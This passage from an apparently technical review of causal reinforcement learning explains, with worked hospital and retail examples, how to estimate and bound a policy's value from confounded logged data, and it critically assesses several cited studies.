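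The main comparison was with a "sequence" model, which predicts what comes next from earlier records. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| World model | Household tasks | Retail service | Airline service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Causal, without interventions | not tested | 23.8 | 13.7 |
| Causal, with the true diagram supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
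| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Causal Compose did best everywhere, but the diagram alone cannot explain this. Agents given the true diagram completed only one more of the 134 household tasks than agents with no world model, and did worse on the airline tasks than agents with the sequence model. Agents using the causal model without interventions did worse than agents with no world model.

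Success depended heavily on how the agent received the information. In a separate test on the service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same true diagram, and immediate feedback raised it to 55%. Causal Compose also checks actions and provides feedback, and the sequence model does not, so comparing the two does not isolate the value of causal structure.

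The service results may also be based on few tasks. Several retail scores match whole numbers of successes out of 21 (33.3% is 7 and 52.4% is 11). If there were 21 tasks, each would account for almost five percentage points. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

Their simulations give a clearer answer about when a causal model should help. The simulated data contained a hidden confounder whose strength, γ, they could vary. They prove that, in a linear system, the best possible model of the recorded data has an extra squared error of at least

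γ² × (shift)²

when the agent chooses its own actions. Here "shift" measures how far the intervention moves the outcome for γ = 1. Doubling the strength of the confounding therefore quadruples this minimum error.

In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the sequence model's error from 0.043 to 16.3. The error of a causal model that had the true diagram stayed at 0.040. The causal model had almost no advantage at γ = 0, where there was no confounding.

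Song and Cai also prove that Causal Compose will find every true arrow if the agent tries the relevant actions often enough. For example, if there are 10 true arrows and each trial has a 10% chance of revealing a given one, about 53 trials per arrow are enough to find all 10 with 95% probability. But the theorem does not limit the number of false arrows, and Causal Compose keeps an arrow after a single positive result, so an evaluator would need a separate test for false arrows.

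### World models without causal structure

Some of the strongest planning programs have no explicit causal structure. Madapathi cites MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and the Dreamer series, whose agents learn from imagined experience in many domains. In both, one large network takes the current state and an action and predicts what happens next.

There is a good argument that such models need only more data and computing power. An agent that sees everything that influences its actions can learn the effects of those actions from recorded frequencies, so a large enough network with enough experience needs no diagram. The network also doesn't need anyone to choose the variables, the step where the methods failed in the light tunnel and in Madapathi's learned-variable model. Explicit structure did not raise the rewards of Yu and colleagues' agents, and the theorems about capable agents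 suggest that some structure may emerge without being built in.

In *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, Yu and Inamura (2026) argue instead that models trained to predict mostly capture statistical regularities, not the mechanisms behind them, and so generalize poorly to interventions. They offer no experiments, and the claim is too strong for agents that learn from their own actions, since those actions are interventions.

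The argument for scale is weaker when the new policy takes actions that the data do not cover. Suppose an agent controls ten dials with five settings each. There are 50 ways to set one dial, but 1,125 ways to set two. A model with a separate rule for each variable can learn from single changes and combine the rules to predict a double change. An ordinary network may also predict double changes well, but accuracy on single changes does not guarantee it. In Madapathi's tests, one ordinary model's score worsened from 0.33 to 0.40 when actions set two variables, while the causal model's score improved from 0.25 to 0.18.

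That comparison used small networks and at most 20 variables, so a much larger network might still close the gap. An evaluator can test a particular world model by leaving some combinations of actions out of its training data and measuring how well it predicts their results. But if a hidden confounder affected the training data, it also affected the held-out records, so a misleading model can pass. The test then needs new data in which a program or a random draw chooses the actions.

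## Computing a policy's value from logged data

If a hospital has recorded everything that influenced its physicians' choices, it can estimate what a new policy would achieve before using it on anyone. If a common cause of treatment and outcome is missing from the records, the hospital can sometimes still make the estimate using other recorded variables. The causal diagram shows which calculation is valid.

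### Adjusting for a recorded common cause

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and physicians treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The records of 1,000 patients look like this:

| Severity | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
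| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Treatment raises the recovery rate in both severity groups, but treated patients recover less often overall because four in five of them are severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients.

To find out what would happen if everyone received treatment x, we weight the recovery rate in each severity group z by that group's share of all patients:

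P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is the *adjustment formula*. (Bareinboim and colleagues misprint its last factor, P(z), as P(x).) Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The same method works for policies that depend on severity. Treating only severe patients has a value of 0.65, barely above the physicians' 0.64.

Suppose instead that the hospital chose treatments by tossing a coin, recorded severity a week later, and got the same table. Then 80% of treated patients became severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Because the coin toss rules out confounding, the raw rates of 0.58 and 0.70 are correct, and the hospital should treat no one. Adjusting for severity would still give 0.70 and 0.55 and recommend treating everyone, because it leaves out the harm that treatment does by making patients severely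 ill.

The two cases differ in one factor. For any x, the rules of probability give

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

In both cases the first factor equals the recorded rate P(y | x, z). If severity comes before treatment, choosing the treatment cannot change it, so the second factor is P(z) and we get the adjustment formula. If treatment causes severity, the second factor is P(z | x) and the sum equals the raw rate, P(y | x). Which case applies depends on the direction of the arrow between treatment and severity, which the table does not show.

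A back-door path is a path between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The general rule, called the *back-door criterion*, is that adjusting for a set of recorded variables is valid if the set blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the action influences. The formula also needs some patients in every severity group to have received each treatment, since otherwise there is no data for estimating some values of P(y | x, z).

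### Sequences of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, the same variable can be affected by earlier actions and influence later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Fast Track, a programme for children with behavioural problems. Counsellors assessed each family at the end of every semester and used the result to decide how many home visits it would get in the next one. A family's status after the first semester is therefore a result of the earlier visits and a cause of the later ones. An analyst has to adjust for this status when estimating the effect of the later visits, but must do so without removing the effect that the earlier visits had through it.

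The sequential adjustment formula solves this by following the order of events. For two decisions, the value of a policy π is the sum, over all values of s₁, x₁, s₂ and x₂, of

P(s₁) π₁(x₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, x₁) π₂(x₂ | s₁, x₁, s₂) E[Y | s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂]

The formula weights the second state, s₂, by P(s₂ | s₁, x₁), so it includes the first action's effect on that state. It uses the evaluated policy's action probabilities instead of the behaviour policy's.

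Bareinboim and colleagues show that, as with a single decision, the formula is valid if the records include everything that influenced each action, except chance factors unrelated to the rest of the model.

The *Survey* tests the sequential formula on a simplified simulation of the home visits, in which extra visits help only families in difficulty. A regression of the final outcome on the number of visits made each visit appear harmful, because families in difficulty received more of them. Making no visits, as this result would suggest, achieved 81% of the best possible value, while visiting everyone would have achieved 94%. The sequential formula found the best policy.

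In *model-based estimation*, the analyst estimates each factor in the formula from the records and then calculates or simulates what the policy would do. When states have the Markov property, this means estimating the probability of each next state. If a recorded variable z influences both the action and the next state, those probabilities need adjusting too:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_z P(s′ | s, a, z) P(z | s)

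In another of the survey's examples, an engine's grade affects both how fast it wears and whether the operator keeps it. Ignoring the grade raises the estimated probability of wear from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers the policy's estimated value from 5.34 to 4.74. Adjusting for the grade gives an estimate of 5.36.

### Weighting the records

*Importance weighting* uses the recorded outcomes directly, without a model of the environment. Each record gets a weight that compares how likely the new policy π and the behaviour policy μ were to take the recorded actions:

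weight = product over steps of π(action | history) / μ(action | history)

For the policy of treating everyone in the hospital, untreated patients get a weight of 0, severe treated patients get 1/0.8 = 1.25, and mild treated patients get 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted recovery rate is (200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.70, the same as before.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that the two methods always agree when the recorded probabilities are known exactly. In a version of their alcohol example where the outcome is either good or bad, the physicians achieve a good outcome in about 41% of cases. Starting everyone on therapy and then moving them to the intensive plan has a value of 0.68 by either method.

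Both methods also fail in the clinic where age is missing from the records. They estimate the value of treatment 0 as 0, although its true value is 0.4.

Even without confounding, a few records can dominate the result. In the alcohol example, only about 5% of patients with S₁ = 1 started with therapy. One group of them makes up 0.5% of the records but has 22% of the total weight.

This problem grows quickly with the number of decisions. If each logged action matches the policy's half the time, the chance that a ten-step record matches throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With so little *overlap* between the two policies, a file of 10,000 records would contain about ten matches, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

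The *Survey* gives an example with twelve records of four decisions each. Only one record matches the policy on all four. It has a total reward of 2.224 and a weight of 16, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. With ten decisions per record, 21 of 40 simulated datasets contained no complete match.

Analysts can reduce the variance of the weights by leaving later actions out of each reward's weight, since a reward cannot depend on them. If the recorded state has the Markov property, they can also weight each state by how much more often the new policy would visit it than the old one did, instead of weighting whole sequences. In the home-visit simulation with 64 decisions, this reduced the variance of the weights from 5.8 billion to about 6. But it relies on the recorded state including everything important.

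A *doubly robust* estimate combines a model with weights. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. On average it is right if either the model or the behaviour policy's probabilities are right. The survey tested this with 500 simulated records of 16 decisions each:

| Method | What was wrong | Average error | Typical size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
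| Model only | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Model only | The model | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | Nothing | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | The model | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | The action probabilities | 0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Both | 1.71 | 7.86 |

The average errors behave as the theory predicts. But a hospital has only one set of records, so the typical size of the error matters more to it. The wrong model on its own had a smaller typical error than the doubly robust method with every component correct.

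An analyst may not notice that overlap is poor. When the survey estimated the variance of the weights from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate was lower for episodes of 64 decisions than for episodes of 32, although the true variance was about 80,000 times higher. Episodes with enormous weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample. A model can also hide poor overlap, because it still makes predictions for actions that hardly appear in the data.

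Real data can be too sparse to evaluate a policy clearly, even when confounding is not a concern. In the HeartSteps trial, which the survey also describes, a phone app randomly decided whether to suggest some activity, five times a day for 42 days. Using data from 37 people, researchers estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps in the following half hour, compared with sending none, but the 95% interval just included zero.

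### When the common cause is missing

If the records omit a common cause, they may not contain a set of variables that blocks every back-door path. The diagram may still provide a formula that uses some other recorded variable. If it does not, the data can at best limit the policy's value to a range.

A simulation in the *Survey* shows how such formulas work, using a retailer that decides whether to offer customers a promotion. The retailer offers more promotions when the market is strong, and customers are also more likely to move a step closer to buying at those times. At the strongest level of confounding, 68% of customers with a promotion move forward, compared with 30% of those without. The simulation's equations give true rates of 61.5% and 36%, so the promotion's real effect is 25.5 percentage points rather than the observed 38.

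*Front-door adjustment* uses a recorded step between the action and the outcome. Here a promotion works by prompting a marketing follow-up. For an action x, an intermediate step m and an outcome y, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Suppose the retailer has no record of market conditions. It can still do the calculation in three steps:

1. Measure how often each action leads to a follow-up. This happens for 80% of customers with a promotion and 20% of those without.
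2. Measure how often customers move forward with and without a follow-up, separately for those who had a promotion and those who did not. Averaging over the two groups, weighted by their sizes, gives 70% with a follow-up and 27.5% without.
3. Combine the two. A promotion gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.615, and no promotion gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.36.

This calculation works only if the promotion affects the outcome solely through follow-ups. If the lower price itself wins customers over, the calculation misses that effect. It also fails if staff choose keen customers for follow-ups, because keenness is then a hidden common cause of the follow-up and the outcome.

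An *instrument* is a variable that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no unrecorded cause with the outcome. In the simulation, a random change in costs makes promotions 15 percentage points more likely and raises the share of customers who move forward by 3.825 points. The cost change affects customers only through the extra promotions, so their effect is 3.825 / 15 = 0.255, which is correct.

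A weak instrument makes this estimate unreliable. An error of one percentage point in the 3.825 changes the estimate by about 0.07. If the cost change moved promotions by only one percentage point, the same error would change the estimate by 1, which is larger than any plausible effect.

Instrumental-variable estimates can also be misleading when an action's effect varies. In the simulation, promotions raise the chance of moving forward by 30 points in a strong market and 21 points in a weak one. The instrument recovers the average effect because the cost change shifts promotions equally in both markets. If it shifted them only in strong markets, the estimate would be 30 points. The method the survey describes for sequential problems avoids this by assuming that hidden factors add to the next state without changing the action's effect.

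Its real-world example is the decision to admit newborns to intensive care, with travel time to a specialist hospital as the instrument. Families who live further away are less likely to get a referral. But if they also get worse care during pregnancy, travel time is related to the baby's health through that care too, and the estimate is wrong. The records alone generally cannot rule this out.

### Using imperfect measurements of the cause

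A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries some information about a hidden cause. Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the cause can leave much of the bias in place.

In the hospital example, where severity influences treatment, the records might contain only a blood test that classifies the severity of 80% of patients correctly. Adjusting for the test gives a recovery rate of 61% with treatment and 66% without, so treatment still looks harmful. Adjusting instead for a nurse's severity rating that is right 90% of the time gives 64% and 62%, so treatment appears to raise recovery by 2 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 15.

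With both proxies, it is possible to recover the right answer. First split the patients by treatment and by the nurse's rating:

| Group | Blood test indicates severe illness | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated, rated severe | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| Treated, rated mild | 38.5% | 77.7% |
| Untreated, rated severe | 61.5% | 45.4% |
| Untreated, rated mild | 21.6% | 78.6% |

The two treated groups contain different shares of severe patients, and their test results reflect that difference. Between these groups, recovery falls by two-thirds of a percentage point for each additional percentage point of patients whose test indicates severe illness. The test indicates severe illness in 50% of all patients. At 50%, the line through the two treated groups gives a recovery rate of 70%, and the line through the untreated groups gives 55%. Both rates are correct, although nobody recorded the true severity.

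For more complicated variables, a *bridge function* h replaces the straight line. The analyst looks for a function of the treatment and the second proxy whose average matches the average outcome at every value of the first proxy:

E[Y | w₁, x] = E[h(w₂, x) | w₁, x]

Averaging h(w₂, x) over all patients then gives the effect of do(x). In the example, h for treated patients is 0.37 when the test indicates severe illness and 1.03 when it indicates mild illness. Only their average, 0.70, has a direct meaning. The individual values are not recovery rates, so they can exceed 1.

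The two proxies must make unrelated errors. The method can fail if the nurse and the blood test both overestimate severity in older patients and age affects recovery. The treatment must not change the test result, and the nurse's rating must not affect recovery except through the treatment. The proxies must also distinguish enough cases, so a test with two possible results is not enough when the hidden condition has five levels.

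In the retail simulation, front-door adjustment and adjustment for market conditions removed the bias at every level of confounding. Estimates based on instruments and proxies also had little bias but varied more from run to run. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumptions of all four methods, so it cannot show how often those assumptions hold in practice.

### Two studies of proxies

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* uses a patient's previous and current recorded states as proxies for a hidden context that persists over time. It uses the recorded probabilities to build a series of matrices that convert the recorded rewards into the rewards expected under a new policy. The method cannot work if the context changes at random at every step, because the previous state then carries no information about the current context.

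The paper tested the method on a simulated nine-hour stay in intensive care, with four levels of illness, three intensities of treatment and a hidden risk profile, either low or high. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one that ignored the confounding. The model's predictions of patients' states were also more accurate from the second hour on.

The theory doesn't explain these results. It corrects only the reward, so the transition probabilities still reflect the situations in which clinicians chose each treatment. The proof also requires inverting a matrix that relates the full hidden state to the previous recorded state. With four levels of illness and two risk profiles, the full state has eight possible values but the recorded state has only four, so the matrix isn't square and has no inverse. The same is true whenever the hidden context has more than one value. A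 1.4% gain in one simulation is weak evidence that the method works despite these problems.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler method on three simulated problems, which involved choosing a drug dose, a price and an advertising bid. The best action depended on a hidden quantity, such as the patient's sensitivity to the drug. The behaviour policy used a biased estimate of this quantity, while the records contained an unbiased but noisy one. The "causal" policy used the noisy estimate, and the standard policy ignored it.

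| Measure, averaged over the three problems | Causal | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 0.712 | 0.432 |
| Error when predicting rewards from logged data | about 0.20 | about 0.39 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual rewards | about 0.17 | about 0.00 |

The 65% improvement in reward does not show how much the method gained by removing confounding, because the causal policy had access to something close to each patient's sensitivity when it chose a dose and the standard policy did not. Any policy with that information should do better, even if it learned from a randomized experiment, where there is no confounding to remove. The correlation of 0.17 suggests that the causal method was still poor at predicting which decisions would turn out well.

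### Moving a policy to another population

A correct estimate for one hospital may not apply to another. Suppose only 20% of patients at a second hospital are severely ill, but recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment are the same as at the first. The second hospital can use the adjustment formula with its own severity shares. Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and treating no one gives 0.70.

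A *selection diagram* shows when this kind of transfer is valid. It adds a marker with an arrow to each variable that may work differently in the two populations. The recovery rates within each severity group carry over if the marker points only to severity, but may not if it also points to recovery, perhaps because the second hospital has more nurses.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine this idea with instruments, negative controls and proxies. Their method uses data from several populations, and the data from any one population need not be sufficient alone. It derives equations for the rewards in the target population, and for the transitions if there is a sequence of decisions. It then estimates the solutions and calculates how uncertain they are.

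Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value within that uncertainty. For example, it would choose a policy with a value between 0.60 and 0.65 over one with a value between 0.50 and 0.80. This makes it less likely to choose actions that look good only because there is little data about them.

Liao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. For single decisions and simple linear models, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. The version for sequences of decisions also assumes normally distributed noise in the transitions. Their numerical experiments support the method.

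The worst case accounts for errors from limited data but not errors in the diagram. If travel time affects babies' health at one of the hospitals in some way other than through admission, the chosen policy's true value may be lower than the calculated worst case, no matter how many records there are.

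## Bounding a policy's value when a common cause was not recorded

Analysts can still calculate causal bounds when a common cause was not recorded and no instrument, pair of proxies or other recorded variable can make up for it. These bounds are the lowest and highest policy values compatible with the data and the analysts' assumptions.

### Bounds with no assumption about the hidden cause

Consider the policy of giving everyone treatment x. It changes nothing for patients who received x anyway, so their recorded outcomes still apply. Nobody knows how the other patients would have fared on x, but their recovery rate must be between 0 and 1. Filling in 0 for them gives the lower bound, and filling in 1 gives the upper bound:

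P(x) E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x)

The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. For the clinic whose records omit age, they are:

| Treatment | Share who received it | Recovery rate among them | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 80% | 37.5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both true values fall inside their ranges. The width of each range is the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it. The same ranges hold for any other clinic with identical records.

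The bounds can refute claims. If a developer predicts that giving everyone treatment 1 will cure 60% of patients, the records prove the prediction wrong.

But the two ranges overlap, so an analyst cannot tell from them which treatment is better, and this is true of Manski bounds in general. Treatment 1's lower bound counts recoveries only among patients who received treatment 1, while treatment 0's upper bound assumes that all of those patients would have recovered under treatment 0, so the lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound. A lower bound also cannot exceed the recovery rate under current practice, because it includes only recoveries that the physicians already achieved. An analyst therefore has to assume something about the hidden cause to recommend a change.

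### Limiting the hidden cause's influence

A *sensitivity model* limits how strongly the hidden cause can affect the choice of action. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) extends a model that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for single decisions. For two patients with the same records but different hidden factors, the model assumes that the odds of treatment for one are at most Γ times the odds for the other.

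If Γ is 1, hidden factors have no influence. If Γ is 1.5 and one patient has a 50% chance of treatment, the other's chance is at most 60%. The clinic's physician always follows a rule based on age, so no finite Γ describes that clinic.

The hospital in which severity influenced treatment is a better example. If its records had omitted severity, they would show that 58% of the 500 treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of the 500 untreated patients.

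To bound the value of treating no one, we need to know how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. For a binary outcome, their odds of recovery under the model would have been within a factor of Γ of the untreated patients' odds, which were 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. With Γ = 1.5, the treated patients' odds would have been between 1.56 and 3.5, or a recovery rate of 61% to 78%. Averaging this with the known 70% for the other half of the patients puts the policy's value between 0.65 and 0.74.

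| Γ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.84 |
| No limit (Manski) | 0.29 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| True value | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With Γ = 1.5, the ranges do not overlap, and treating no one wrongly appears to be better. Physicians in this hospital treated severely ill patients at odds of 4 to 1 and mildly ill patients at odds of 1 to 4, so the true Γ is 16. The ranges are reliable only if the assumed Γ is at least that large.

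Instead of choosing a single limit, analysts can report the Γ at which the conclusion fails, which Namkoong and colleagues call the *design sensitivity*. Here it is about 1.69, and at that Γ both policies could have a value of 0.64. Readers can then discuss whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

### How the uncertainty grows over many decisions

A hidden cause can influence every decision in a sequence. Importance weighting multiplies together one weight per decision, and each weight can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ. With Γ = 1.5 and ten decisions, a record's total weight can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the estimated survival rate is 50%, dividing by 58 gives a lower bound below 1%, and multiplying by 58 gives a number far above 100%.

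Namkoong and colleagues give a simple example of the danger. The reward depends only on a hidden coin toss, which also slightly affects each action. With Γ = 1.5, the behaviour policy picks action 1 about 55% of the time after heads, when the reward is 1, and 45% after tails, when the reward is 0.

The reward appears in about 88% of the records where all ten decisions were action 1, but in only 12% of those where all ten were action 0. No matter how much data they had, an analyst who ignored the coin would conclude that always choosing action 1 is far better than always choosing action 0, although both policies have a value of 0.5.

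Bounds stay much narrower if hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is plausible when an expert makes the first choice and the staff then follow a protocol. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an unrecorded condition such as undiagnosed heart failure can delay the first antibiotics, but the researchers assume that later treatment depends on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

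Even with one affected decision, the bound depends on how it is calculated. A simple lower bound divides every positive reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by it. For the hospital's policy of treating no one, with Γ = 1.5, this bound is 0.70 / 1.5 = 0.47, well below the 0.65 in the table. It is too low because it also reduces the recoveries of patients whose untreated outcomes are known.

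Namkoong and colleagues instead fit a regression that penalizes overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. For a single yes-or-no outcome, this gives the same answer as the odds calculation above, but it also works with continuous outcomes and later decisions.

A test on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The hidden cause changed the odds of receiving antibiotics by a factor of 5. The proposed bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any Γ, the assumed maximum for this factor, up to 5.6, while the simple bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

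A second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, showed that the bounds can also prevent a mistake. Standard evaluation favoured a worse policy, but with Γ = 2, the bounds showed that hidden factors could account for its whole apparent advantage.

The assumption that unrecorded factors affect only one decision must be justified separately. Namkoong and colleagues cite an emergency physician who told them that such factors often influence the first antibiotics. That is a good reason to worry about the first decision, but it does not show that later decisions are unaffected. Physicians may also adjust fluids according to how a patient looks, which would make the bounds too narrow. The assumption held in the simulations because Namkoong and colleagues built it in. Extending the method to even two to five affected decisions leads to a harder optimization problem, which they leave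 open.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another way to limit the growth, by assuming that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, given the current state. Analysts can then compute bounds even for problems with no fixed end. The assumption might suit a shop whose daily disruptions are unrelated, but it does not suit treatment decisions for a patient with undiagnosed heart failure, which persists from one decision to the next.

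### Learning a policy from the worst case

A learner can use bounds to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one, by looking for the policy with the highest guaranteed value. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add this idea to the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that trains a neural network to predict the total reward following each action. Their version, Causal-DQN, learns by watching a demonstrator:

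1. Record the state, the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state.
2. For the action that the demonstrator took, set the usual target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. For every other action, set a pessimistic target, which is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state. The program estimates this state by sampling possible states and taking the one with the lowest value.
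4. Adjust the network's predictions for all the actions towards these targets.

On average, this produces a lower bound on the best achievable value of each action:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) [average reward + γ × average value of the next state] + (1 − P(x | s)) [lowest reward + γ × value of the worst next state]

If there is no next step, this is the Manski lower bound. In the clinic, the bound is 0 for treatment 0 and 0.3 for treatment 1, so the method would choose treatment 1, the worse one. That choice would achieve the guaranteed 0.3, but the physicians were already achieving that. Maximizing a lower bound protects against the worst case, and it tends to favour actions the demonstrator often took.

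Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but part of it was hidden from the learner. In Pong, for example, the learner could not see the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked more effective than they were.

The three baselines were an ordinary DQN that learned by playing the masked game, one that learned from the demonstrator, and a version of the second with a memory. The table shows average scores after a million training steps. The last row scales each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

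| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | DQN with memory, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 485.6 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 164.8 | 980.0 |
| Mean of all 12, scaled | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

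Causal-DQN beat every baseline in all 12 games and beat the demonstrator in seven of them, which shows that pessimistic bounds can work with images.

However, some features of the test favoured the method. Training lasted a million steps, but Li and colleagues note that the DQN that learns from its own play usually starts to improve after about three million. Causal-DQN also kept receiving new examples from the demonstrator during training, which would be impossible for a hospital with a fixed set of records. None of the three baselines simply imitated the demonstrator. Causal-DQN favours the demonstrator's usual actions, so comparing it with an imitator would help to show how much of the gain comes from the bounds.

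The hidden information was also less important than it might be in medicine. Li and colleagues chose what to mask based on what the demonstrator looked at, but a player can win at Pong by watching only the ball and its own paddle. A physician may be unable to treat a patient safely without knowing about the heart failure.

Less pessimistic methods use a sensitivity limit at each step. The equation in the *Survey* starts from the usual average and subtracts a penalty based on the worst outcomes, which are the worst third if the limit on the odds is 2. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops a learning algorithm for hidden factors that are redrawn at each step and tests it on healthcare data.

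Many offline learning methods already make pessimistic estimates, but for reasons other than hidden confounding. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that this does not correct for hidden confounders. Treatment 1 is common in the clinic's records, so a penalty on rare actions would leave its misleading recovery rate of 37.5% largely unchanged.

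### Using old records to shorten an experiment

Bounds too wide for choosing a policy can still make an experiment more efficient. Bareinboim and colleagues start from the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which repeatedly chooses the treatment with the highest optimistic estimate. This estimate is the treatment's average result so far plus a margin that shrinks as the treatment gets more trials. Their version, UCB⁺, also keeps the estimate within the Manski bounds.

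UCB⁺ was tested in two versions of the clinic. In the first, treatment 0 has a true value of 0.4, while treatment 1 has a true value of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.3 from the records. UCB⁺ caps its optimistic estimate for treatment 1 at 0.3, so it settled on treatment 0 almost immediately. Over 10,000 patients, the cap lowers the theoretical upper limit on the expected number of recoveries lost to experimenting from about 247 to about 1.3.

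In the second version, the clinic in the table above, the upper bound for treatment 1 is 0.5. That bound is higher than treatment 0's true value, so it does not exclude treatment 1, and UCB⁺ did no better or worse than ordinary UCB. An algorithm that pooled the old records with the new results did worst, and 10,000 patients were not enough to remove the bias completely.

UCB⁺ follows the old bounds when they conflict with the new results. This is reasonable if the records are plentiful and come from the same kind of patients, but a hospital whose patients have changed could exclude the best treatment.

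*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* applies a similar idea to longer problems. It uses bounds from confounded records to give an online learner extra rewards as hints about which states are promising.

### Bounds for doses, and faster calculations

Manski bounds are of little use for an exact dose. If hardly anyone received exactly 10 mg, the bounds on the average outcome at that dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, run from almost 0 to almost 1. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) addresses this by assuming that small changes in dose have limited effects.

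Suppose 60% of patients who received 8 mg recovered, and each extra milligram can change their recovery rate by at most two percentage points. If they had received 10 mg instead, between 56% and 64% would have recovered. Averaging such ranges over all the doses patients received bounds the overall recovery rate at 10 mg, even if nobody received that dose.

Zhang adds a second assumption, that the hidden make-up of the patients also changes gradually from one dose to the next. An earlier method used only two reference points to link the dose of interest to the data. Zhang uses all the reference points and proves that the resulting bounds are the tightest possible under these assumptions. But the analyst must decide in advance how quickly outcomes and prescribing can change, so these two rates play much the same role as Γ.

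Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained one neural network on many simulated causal models so that it could estimate bounds for new questions without a separate derivation for each. They tested it on systems with two yes-or-no variables. With 400 records, the network took about 25 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for an earlier method, and both gave ranges with an average width of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 records, the network's ranges were only slightly wider, at 0.70.

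(The "causal bound" that Fiskus and Shaham (2025), in *Turning Sand to Gold*, use to speed up training is something different. It limits a training error and assumes that there are no hidden confounders.)

### Deploying the policy, measuring the cause or running an experiment

A cautious rule is to deploy a policy only if the lower bound on its value exceeds the value of current practice. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues call this conservative deployment, and give "policy improves survival by 2–8% under plausible confounding" as an example of a result that could support it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and otherwise collecting data that resolve the confounding.

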